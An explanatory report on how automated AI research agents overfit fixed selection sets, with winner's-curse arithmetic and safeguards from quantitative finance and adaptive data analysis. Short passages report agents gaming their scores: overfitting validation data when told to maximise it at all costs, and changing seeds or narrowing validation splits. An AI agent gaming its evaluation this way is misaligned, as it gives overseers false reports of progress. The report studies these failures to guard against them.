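# Overfitting to a fixed test set by automated research agents, and the safeguards quantitative finance suggests

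## Why the best of many tries looks better than it is

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and judges experiments with little or no human input. It repeatedly changes a program, scores the result on a fixed set of data, and keeps the change if the score improves. After a few hundred rounds, the best score reflects both real progress and luck, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell how much of each. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set. Investors in quantitative finance, who pick trades by statistical rules, ran into the same problem earlier, once computers made it easy to test thousands of rules on past prices.

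### The loop and its data

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released the best-known example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. It has three main files. The agent edits only one, a script that defines and trains a small language model. The second file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The third contains plain-text instructions written by a human. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score, "validation bits per byte", measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. The agent keeps an edit if it improves the score and otherwise returns to the previous version. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

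Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, so the search found real improvements. Other searches have been larger. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a team of agents ran 1,197 trials in its main runs, where each trial is one candidate that the loop scores. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human record on a training-speed task, taking 2,930 steps instead of 2,990.

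Separating the data by how the loop uses it helps show where luck enters. The model learns from the training set. The loop uses scores on the selection set, usually called the validation or development set, to choose between candidates. A sealed set is kept from the agent and used to score the final candidate after the search ends. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this design for their agent experiments in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agent could ask for a validation score, but only the experimenters could see the holdout score. Karpathy's setup has a training set and a selection set but no sealed set.

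A dataset labeled a test set becomes a selection set when researchers reuse it across many experiments. Fleuret points out in his lecture notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*, that thousands of researchers have used some datasets, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, in millions of experiments.

### How large the luck is

The score of candidate $i$ is $\hat{a}_i = \mu_i + Z_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its true performance and $Z_i$ is a measurement error that averages zero. Each score is unbiased on its own. But a candidate is more likely to score highest when its error is positive, so the winner's error averages more than zero. Selection luck is the part of a winner's score that comes from picking the highest of several noisy measurements. The effect is generally called the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, trace the second name to a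 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, and study the problem in business experiments, where a company tests several versions of a web page and launches the one that did best.

The size of the effect is easiest to work out when all candidates are equally good. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. Suppose the $N$ errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all of them fall below some value $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one does. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected maximum,

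$$m_N = \int x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. It comes to about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A popular shortcut, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, is too high at these sizes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four draws when the true value is 1.03, and for 100 draws it still gives 3.0.

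Suppose 100 candidates are scored on a selection set of 1,000 questions, and each would answer 80% of all such questions correctly. The standard error of one candidate's score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or 1.26 percentage points. The best of the 100 should score about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is $2.5 \times 1.26 \approx 3.2$ points. A report would give 83.2% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, even if the code had no bugs and everyone was honest. The winner's inflation is the gap between its score on the selection set and its true performance.

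| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

The size of the selection set matters more than the number of trials. In this example, quadrupling the number of questions halves every figure, while increasing the trials from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a point.

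The last column is probably closer to practice. A hundred edits of one script, all scored on the same questions, will mostly get the same questions right. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the standard way of writing such errors: $\sqrt{\rho}$ times a part that all candidates share, plus $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times a part of each candidate's own, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The shared part moves every score up or down together. It can't decide who wins, and it averages zero. Only the private part feeds the selection, and at a correlation of 0.9 its size is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ of the total, so 3.2 points shrink to about 1. (An unusually easy selection set can still flatter everybody by a point or more, but the search didn't cause that.)

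Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much testing every configuration on the same questions reduces the winner's bias. They tested eight configurations of one language model with a total of 64 exam questions. When all eight answered the same 64, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each answered eight different questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Part of that difference comes from the smaller question sets, and the rest comes from losing the correlation between scores that shared questions produce.

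Selection bias is largest when all the candidates are equally good, because the one with the largest error in its favor then wins. The winner's error can never be larger than that, and a clearly better candidate can win without luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a version of this result, showing that real differences between candidates can only reduce the selection bias.

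Training also adds noise, because it starts from random numbers, and the same code run with another random seed gives a somewhat different model. Picard scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found it surprisingly easy to find one that did much better than average. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) reports running the same language model training code with different random numbers. The initial weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness later in training had little effect. An agent that runs each idea once can keep a useless edit because it came with a good seed. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) guards against this by first measuring the spread between seeds, then rerunning the agent's best result on fresh ones. Luck in the questions remains, though, because the rerun is scored on the same selection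 set.

### What changes when each try depends on the last

So far, the candidates could all have been chosen before any were scored. A research agent instead uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is adaptive reuse of the selection set. The inflation can then exceed the values in the table above.

As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 questions have yes-or-no answers, and an agent can flip the model's answer to one question at a time, keeping the flip whenever the score rises. After 1,000 trials, the model has a perfect score, but its accuracy on new questions is still 80%. The inflation is 20 points, compared with about 4 for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, because the agent gained a little information about the selection set from each flip and built on it. An agent that edits a training script has far less control over individual answers. But when Bertran and colleagues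 gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the agents reliably overfit.

A keep-if-better loop also has an opposing effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Each new candidate has to beat the current best, whose score already contains some luck, so the threshold is too high unless the new candidate shares that luck. This would make the loop more cautious but also lead it to reject some real improvements, although their experiments didn't isolate the mechanism. The arithmetic for fixed candidates is therefore a reference point for an adaptive search, and how far a real agent departs from it has to be measured.

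### An inflated report and a worse choice

Picking the best of many tries can do two kinds of harm, which people often confuse. The reported score can be too high even when the chosen model is a good choice, or the search can pick a model that is worse than another it had available, perhaps worse than the one it started from. Berman and colleagues connect the two with an identity. In this report's terms, the winner's inflation equals the amount by which its score exceeds the best candidate's true performance, plus the regret, which is how far the winner's true performance falls below the best candidate's.

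In the experiment with eight configurations and 64 shared questions, the regret was 0.44 points, so the winner's inflation was $3.09 + 0.44 = 3.53$ points. Nearly all of that was error in the reported score, and someone who only wanted to deploy a good configuration lost less than half a point. The contrast is greater with the 100 equally good candidates, where inflation is at its largest and the regret is exactly zero.

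Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With only 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On grade-school mathematics, the scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for instructions that were 0.9 points worse than the original ones.

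Keep-if-better can go wrong in this second way even with a single candidate. An edit that truly lowers performance by one standard error of the measured difference will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, Hu and Tang calculate, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the logged gain is about half a standard error even though the change did harm. Such false improvements become more common as good ideas run out. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of such loops and found that the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward.

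Which harm matters depends on how the number is used. Someone choosing between two models only needs their order to be right, but someone deciding whether a result justifies its cost, or whether there is any effect at all, needs the size to be right. The positions in the following sections often concern different harms. Finance writers mostly ask whether a reported profit exists, while benchmark researchers often ask whether the better model on the old test is still better on a new one. They can therefore reach different conclusions about the same search and both be right.

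### Leakage and gaming

A false success can come from selection luck, leakage or gaming. Selection luck requires only noisy scores and a choice among them. Leakage is information that reaches a model in testing but would be missing in real use. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which one of 138 hypotheses about betting markets passed its test by using trading volume from the period it was meant to predict. Gaming means raising the score by exploiting how the test computes it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the seed and narrowing the validation split as known examples in single-score loops.

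### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

Zhang's project applies a loop like Karpathy's to trading. In machine learning, a lower validation loss usually means a better model, but Zhang argues that in trading research the same loop is "a machine for producing false discoveries".

In quantitative finance, the selection set is a stretch of market history. A backtest simulates a trading rule on past market data. Suppose the rule is to buy an index fund after three days of falling prices and sell it a week later. A program steps through the old prices day by day, makes the trades the rule calls for, subtracts trading costs, and adds up what an investor would have earned.

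The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a short-term government bill pays) divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of the returns). A rule that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Analysts with monthly returns divide the monthly average by the monthly standard deviation and multiply by $\sqrt{12}$, as *Credit Information in Earnings Calls* (2022) does, because over a year the average grows twelvefold while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$.

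The same arithmetic applies to the best of many Sharpe ratios, because a Sharpe ratio is a signal divided by noise. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) shows that multiplying the ratio by the square root of the backtest's length gives a t-score. For a rule with no skill, the standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio is then about one divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.45 for a five-year backtest. The best of 100 independent, worthless rules tested over those five years should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, more than twice that of the rule in the example above. Correlation between the rules reduces this effect too. *A post hoc test on the Sharpe ratio* (2019) applies the same factor, $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, to the spread between the best and worst of a group of strategies.

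Halving that error would take twenty years of prices instead of five. A machine-learning team can often write or buy more test questions, but finance researchers can't create more price history, and old prices may come from market conditions that no longer exist. Because they had so little data and so many rules to try, finance researchers had good reason to develop corrections for the number of trials.

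## The case from quantitative finance: discount a result by the number of tries

Many researchers in quantitative finance hold that nobody can judge a backtest without knowing how many others the researcher ran to find it. Take a trading rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 over five years. If it is the only rule anyone tested, that is good evidence, because a rule without skill does this well less than 1% of the time. If it is the best of 100 rules tested, its result is about what we would expect even if all 100 were worthless. The charts and returns could be identical in both cases. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) concludes that leaving out the number of trials "makes it impossible to assess the risk of overfitting".

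They compare the omission to an old fraud. A manager emails 10,240 people a forecast for the next month, telling half of them that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. They have seen nothing false. They just don't know how many emails he sent. (Bailey and colleagues think most analysts who do the equivalent with backtests believe their own results.)

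Their own demonstration used 1,000 days of random prices, which no trading rule could predict. They searched for the best monthly rule by varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggers an exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which was significant at the 1% level in a test that treated it as the only rule tried.

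### The best Sharpe ratio to expect from worthless rules

To discount a result for the number of tries, we first need to know how well the best of $N$ worthless rules can be expected to do. The integral given earlier for this expected maximum, $m_N$, has no simple solution, but a good approximation needs only $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For a high value $x$, the chance $\Phi(x)^N$ that all $N$ errors fall below it is close to $e^{-N(1-\Phi(x))}$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for large $N$ this curve approaches a Gumbel distribution,

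$$P(\max \le x) \approx \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a)/b}\right),$$

where $a$ sets the location and $b$ the width. Matching the two curves at two points gives both constants. At $x = a$ the Gumbel curve equals $e^{-1}$, so $N(1-\Phi(a)) = 1$ and $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. At $x = a + b$ the match requires $N(1-\Phi(a+b)) = 1/e$, so $a + b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$. A Gumbel distribution has mean $a + \gamma b$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Substituting gives the two inverse values weights of $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$:

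$$m_N \approx 0.423\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne)).$$

For 100 trials, the two inverse values are 2.326 and 2.680, and their weighted average is $0.423 \times 2.326 + 0.577 \times 2.680 = 2.53$. (The exact integral gives 2.51.) Multiplying 2.53 by the standard error for five years of data, $1/\sqrt{5}$, gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.13, which is more precise than the 1.1 above.

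Bailey and colleagues then turn the formula around. Suppose an investor takes a Sharpe ratio of $S$ seriously, and wants enough data that the best worthless rule won't reach $S$ on average. Over $y$ years the best worthless rule averages $m_N/\sqrt{y}$. Setting this equal to $S$ and solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length:

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{m_N}{S}\right)^2.$$

The expected maximum over 45 trials is 2.24, and its square is 5.0. At a target of 1, a researcher with five years of data therefore reaches the limit after 45 independent tries.

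| Independent trials | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Years needed at a target of 1 | Years needed at a target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 14.9 | 60 |

Raising the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the data needed, while halving the size of the target effect quadruples it. This makes it hard to detect modest, realistic profits with only a few years of prices.

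With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless rules has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, but the chance that it reaches 1 is about 44%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 235 trials. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that someone who goes beyond 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1. They also point out that a backtest longer than the minimum can still be overfit.

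### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum length is useful for planning a search. To judge the winner afterwards, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare its Sharpe ratio with a threshold that depends on the search:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; m_N.$$

The factor $m_N$ is the expected maximum given above, and $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. If all the rules are worthless and independent, $\sqrt{V}$ is the standard error of one Sharpe ratio, and the threshold for 100 trials over five years is again 1.13.

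The second step allows for error in the winner's own Sharpe ratio. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives a formula equivalent to

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 - \gamma_3 \widehat{SR} + \tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_4 - 1)\widehat{SR}^2}{T-1}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the winner's Sharpe ratio, $T$ is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period (monthly for monthly returns, not annual). Skewness, $\gamma_3$, measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis, $\gamma_4$, measures how much of their variation comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Both affect $s$ because the average and the volatility are estimated from the same returns. When a rule earns small steady gains and occasionally suffers a crash, one bad month both lowers the average and raises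 the volatility, so the estimated ratio varies more from sample to sample. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase $s$, which lowers a winner's score towards one half.

Suppose the best of 100 independent rules has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months. The monthly equivalent is 0.433, and the threshold of 1.13 becomes 0.327 per month. With normal returns, $s$ is 0.136, the fraction is $0.106 / 0.136 = 0.78$, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is $\Phi(0.78)$, also 0.78. If this had been the only rule tried, the threshold would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio 0.999. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6 would lower the ratio for the best of 100 from 0.78 to 0.74. The best rule would have needed a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 with normal returns.

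Both $N$ and $V$ can distort the threshold. The formula assumes independent trials, but most searches try many versions of a few ideas. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated 500 worthless rules and recorded the largest absolute t-statistic. It averaged 3.26 when the rules were independent, but only 1.90 when they came in ten groups of copies, which is what ten independent rules would give. So $N$ should be the effective number of independent trials, which is hard to estimate. Measuring $V$ from the trials helps a little, because similar rules have similar Sharpe ratios, which reduce $V$ and therefore the threshold. But it also lets anyone lower the threshold by adding near-copies of one mediocre rule, or raise it by including some terrible ones.

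A rule with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 can have much less than a 95% chance of having skill. If 100 of 1,000 searches end with a genuinely profitable rule, a test that catches half of those passes 50 good rules. If it also passes 5% of the 900 worthless rules that the other searches select, or 45 rules, nearly half of what passes is false. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, September 2025) lists mistaking the score for the probability of skill among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios. The paper keeps the deflated ratio but adds Bayesian methods for estimating the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The journal version, *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), proposes the corrections as a reporting standard.

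Another revision changes the standard error, because the original formula doesn't account for the long calm and long turbulent stretches in markets. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive an explicit formula for a standard model of such clustering. Even with these revisions, the test needs a trustworthy count of trials. Some researchers now keep that count as they work. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, set the threshold from a log of every variant they evaluated, and they could add entries to the log but not delete them.

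No version of the deflated Sharpe ratio detects leakage. Gencay planted a rule that used future prices. Its Sharpe ratio was 35, and it passed easily because luck could not plausibly produce a ratio that high.

### A higher hurdle when nobody kept count

Someone reading a finance journal usually can't deflate a result by the number of tries, because many people have searched the same market data and published only what worked. In 2016 Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu proposed a higher hurdle for everyone instead. They counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested, where a factor is a variable that is supposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. By convention, a factor counted as a discovery if its t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) was above 2. A worthless factor reaches that level in one direction or the other about 5% of the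 time, so about 16 out of 316 worthless factors would pass. The teaching text *Backtesting and Validation* cites their work for the point that a hurdle of 2 is too lenient given the size of this "factor zoo".

They proposed a hurdle of about 3. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 316 tests it demands a t-statistic of 3.78, and at a hurdle of 3 it would cover only 18 tests. So 3 is mild by that standard. Bonferroni's method guards against even one false discovery, and gentler methods that accept a small share of them lead to lower hurdles. (Economists disagree about whether 3 is too strict.)

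A trading rule's t-statistic grows only with the square root of the number of years of data, so a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 on average, and 36 years to reach 3.

In a talk, Harvey (2015) illustrated the problem with 200 random series, all with a true average return of zero. One of them had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, which is close to the 2.7 expected from the best of 200 and just below the new hurdle. The best of 1,000 worthless rules averages more than 3, so a fixed hurdle stops working once a single search gets large enough. Harvey, Liu and Zhu set their hurdle for a field in which hundreds of papers each reported a result, and it gives little protection against one program that makes a thousand attempts.

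Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* describes a discount that depends on the number of tests. The analyst converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-statistic and then a p-value, corrects the p-value for the number of tests, and converts it back into a Sharpe ratio. Suppose the best of 20 rules has a t-statistic of 3 after five years, which means a Sharpe ratio of 1.34. Its p-value is 0.0027. Bonferroni's correction multiplies that by 20, giving 0.054, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.93 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.86, a discount of 36%. For a t-statistic of 5, the same steps give a discount of only 12%. The common rule of thumb among investors, halving the Sharpe ratio of every backtest, therefore discounts the strongest results too much and marginal ones too little.

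López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, prove that published t-statistics can't show how many discoveries are false without a count of the tries, if the published results come from a search and the statistics come from the same data as the search. A journal full of t-statistics just above 3 would appear whether each researcher had tested a few good ideas or a thousand bad ones. The proof undermines several recent studies that used published t-statistics to conclude that most published factors are real, and it equally undermines any claim from the same numbers that most are false.

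### The Reality Check

In 2000, the econometrician Halbert White introduced a test he called the Reality Check, which uses the past returns of every rule tried rather than a formula for the maximum.

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per day and one column per rule. Each entry is the rule's return that day minus the return of a benchmark, such as holding an index fund. The winner is the rule with the highest average. The analyst then builds an artificial history, called a bootstrap sample, by drawing short runs of consecutive days at random from the table, allowing repeats, until it is as long as the real one. From each rule's average in the artificial history, the analyst subtracts the same rule's average in the real one, which leaves only sampling error, and records the largest difference. The analyst repeats this for a thousand artificial histories, and the p-value is the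 share of them in which the largest difference exceeded the winner's real average.

Each day that the analyst draws includes every rule's result for that day, so rules that moved together in the real history also move together in the artificial ones. The largest difference among a hundred near-copies is then hardly bigger than the difference for one rule. The Reality Check therefore doesn't need an effective number of trials, and it doesn't assume normal returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio needs $N$ and $V$, but an analyst can compute it from a few summary numbers, whereas the bootstrap requires the full returns of every rule, including the failures.

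Bad rules make the test less sensitive. The subtraction treats a rule that steadily lost money as though it had matched the benchmark, and if the rule's returns are volatile, it often produces the largest difference. A researcher with one good rule can therefore fail the test because of bad rules that nobody would have used. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each rule's average by its standard error and keeps clearly inferior rules from influencing the p-value.

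Another option is a conditional test, which works out how the winner's Sharpe ratio should be distributed given that it was the highest. Pav (2019, revised January 2026) compared this test with Bonferroni's correction and an adjustment based on Hansen's work. The conditional test kept to its stated false-positive rate, but in some settings it had little power to detect real skill.

Nikolopoulos objects that these corrections assume the researcher knows the number of candidate rules. He argues that in machine learning this number is often implicit or "effectively infinite", because each choice depends on earlier results.

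### The probability of backtest overfitting

The tests so far concern the winner. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, instead study the act of choosing: if one picks the best rule on part of the data, how often does it turn out worse than the median rule on the rest? They estimate this with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

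1. Put the returns of all $N$ rules side by side in a table, one column per rule and one row per period.
2. Cut the table by time into an even number of equal blocks, $S$.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the training half and leave the others as the testing half. Do this in every possible way.
4. For each split, find the rule with the best score on the training half.
5. Rank that rule among all $N$ on the testing half, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and compute the relative rank $\omega = \text{rank}/(N+1)$.
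6. Convert it to a logit, $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the rule falls below the median.
7. Report the share of splits in which the logit is zero or less.

The logit spreads out the ranks near the top and bottom, which makes their distribution easier to plot, but it doesn't change which splits count as failures.

A small example has four rules and four blocks. The entries are profits, and for simplicity the score is total profit instead of the Sharpe ratio.

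| Rule | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four blocks can form a training half in six ways.

| Training half | Best rule there | Its profit on the testing half | Its rank there (4 is best) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | W | −3 | 1 | −1.39 |
| A, C | X | 6 | 4 | 1.39 |
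| A, D | X | 5 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B, C | X | 6 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B, D | X | 5 | 4 | 1.39 |
| C, D | Y | −2 | 1 | −1.39 |

The chosen rule falls below the median in two of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 33%. Rule X performs well throughout and is usually chosen. W and Y each have one very good block, and each is chosen when the training half pairs that block with the right second block.

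When every rule is pure noise, the rule that does best on one half of the data is equally likely to rank anywhere on the other half, so the estimated probability of overfitting should average about 50%. Bailey and colleagues tried the procedure on their 8,800 monthly rules for random prices and got 55%. They then added a real effect by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not far above the 1.27 from random prices, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They suggest rejecting any result above 5%, a threshold that would still have rejected the real effect.

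The estimate also falls as the amount of data grows. Over 1,000 days, with 99 worthless rules and one whose Sharpe ratio was 1, the probability was 70% to 80%. Adding another 100 worthless rules raised it to between 75% and 85%. Doubling the number of days lowered it to between 40% and 50%.

Values can also be well above 50%, which means that picking the winner does harm. This happens when good stretches tend to be followed by bad ones. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* simulates rules whose gains fade back towards a fixed level. The better a rule did in the first half, the worse it did in the second, so a search over such rules favours the ones that are about to do badly.

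Bailey and colleagues compute a margin of error below one percentage point for the procedure's estimate, but they treat the 12,870 splits as separate observations. All the splits are made from the same 16 blocks, so the true uncertainty is considerably larger. In simulations with a known answer, the estimate was off by 2.1 points on average and by 9.9 at worst. Those figures come from averaging over 1,000 simulated data sets in each setting, and an investor has only one history, so the error could be larger.

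Ranks also don't measure absolute profit. Subtracting 10 from every entry in the example leaves the ranks and the 33% estimate unchanged, though every rule now loses money on every split. Conversely, if all the rules are about equally good, the choice between them is mostly luck and the estimate is high, even when any of them would have made money. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report how often the chosen rule loses money on the testing half.

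The table must contain every rule tried, because leaving out the failures makes the estimated probability of overfitting too low. But for a guided search, in which earlier results steer later tries, Bailey and colleagues would include only the end result of each search. A keep-if-better loop that runs once then produces only one column, which can't be ranked against anything. They also warn against letting a search optimise the estimated probability of overfitting, since the search would then overfit that number too.

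### Holding data back

Bailey and colleagues distrust the simpler safeguard of a sealed test set, partly for practical reasons. Market history is public, so a researcher may already have used the "hidden" years, and any experienced trader remembers roughly what prices did. A held-out period is often too short to support a firm conclusion, and if it covers the latest years, researchers can't use the data most relevant to the future in their search.

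They also object that a held-out test ignores the number of trials. The objection holds only if researchers go back and try again after seeing the result. When researchers score one chosen rule once on data not used in the search, the earlier trials don't bias the score. Nikolopoulos showed this with simulations in which he generated worthless rules, chose the one with the largest t-statistic in either direction, and tested it on later data.

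| Worthless rules tried | Average t-statistic of the winner, search data | Average t-statistic of the same rule, later data | Searches with a "significant" winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The averages ignore the sign, so a worthless rule should score 0.80. Scores in the search column rise, but those in the later-data column do not. In finance, the surest way to get unseen data is to wait. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices.

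Nikolopoulos adds a check that needs no count of trials. Before trusting a research pipeline on real prices, a researcher runs all of it, from data preparation to the final choice of rule, on artificial prices whose returns cannot be predicted. He proposes five kinds of artificial prices. The simplest is plain noise. Another has realistic runs of calm and turbulence, and a third imitates the small back-and-forth movements that appear when trades alternate between buyers' and sellers' prices. If the chosen rule does better on held-out artificial data than chance allows, the pipeline has a fault, such as a coding error that gives the rule access to future prices. The deflated Sharpe ratio missed an error of this kind in Gencay's experiment.

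A developer could also tune a pipeline until it passes, so Nikolopoulos recommends that the auditor keep the exact settings of the final artificial data private. Faults in the real data are harder to catch with artificial data. If a stock database leaves out companies that went bankrupt, or a language model has memorized how a share price moved, the artificial prices don't reproduce the problem, and the pipeline passes.

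## The case from adaptive data analysis: limit what the test set reveals

The corrections in finance need a count of trials, which is hard to define when each score affects what an agent tries next. In 2014 a group of theoretical computer scientists began instead to study how much information about the selection set gets back to the searcher. This approach limits the feedback, because if little information gets back, the search can't adapt to chance patterns in that data, however many candidates it tries.

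*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) states the problem in a general form. An analyst has $n$ data points drawn at random from a population and uses them to estimate one population average after another, such as the accuracy of each new model. The paper examines how many averages the analyst can estimate before some estimate is badly wrong. If the analyst chooses all the averages beforehand, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. If each choice depends on earlier estimates, and each estimate is a plain average over the data, the data needed can grow in direct proportion to the number of averages. Methods that control false discoveries in a stream of tests don't solve this, because they require each test to stay valid whatever the earlier outcomes were.

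### Random guesses that climb a leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill. A competition hides the yes-or-no answers to $n$ questions and gives each submission its score. The attacker submits $k$ lists of coin flips, keeps the lists that scored above one half, and then answers each question by a majority vote among them.

A list of coin flips scores one half on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The lists that beat one half do so by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, so each kept list is right on any given question with probability $1/2 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$. About $k/2$ lists survive. On one question, the number of correct votes should exceed half of the votes by $0.2k/\sqrt{n}$, while chance moves it by about $0.35\sqrt{k}$ either way. The ratio of the two is $0.56\sqrt{k/n}$, and the majority is right with probability

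$$\Phi\!\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 1,000 questions, the vote scores about 57% after 100 random lists and 71% after 1,000. The best single list out of 1,000 would score only about 55%. On new questions, the vote's expected score is exactly 50%. The attacker can write all the random lists before seeing any score, so a single adaptive step at the end causes all the overfitting.

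Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The public score used 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden labels, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The final submission's public score was strongly biased, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the attack, because it works whenever scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points here.

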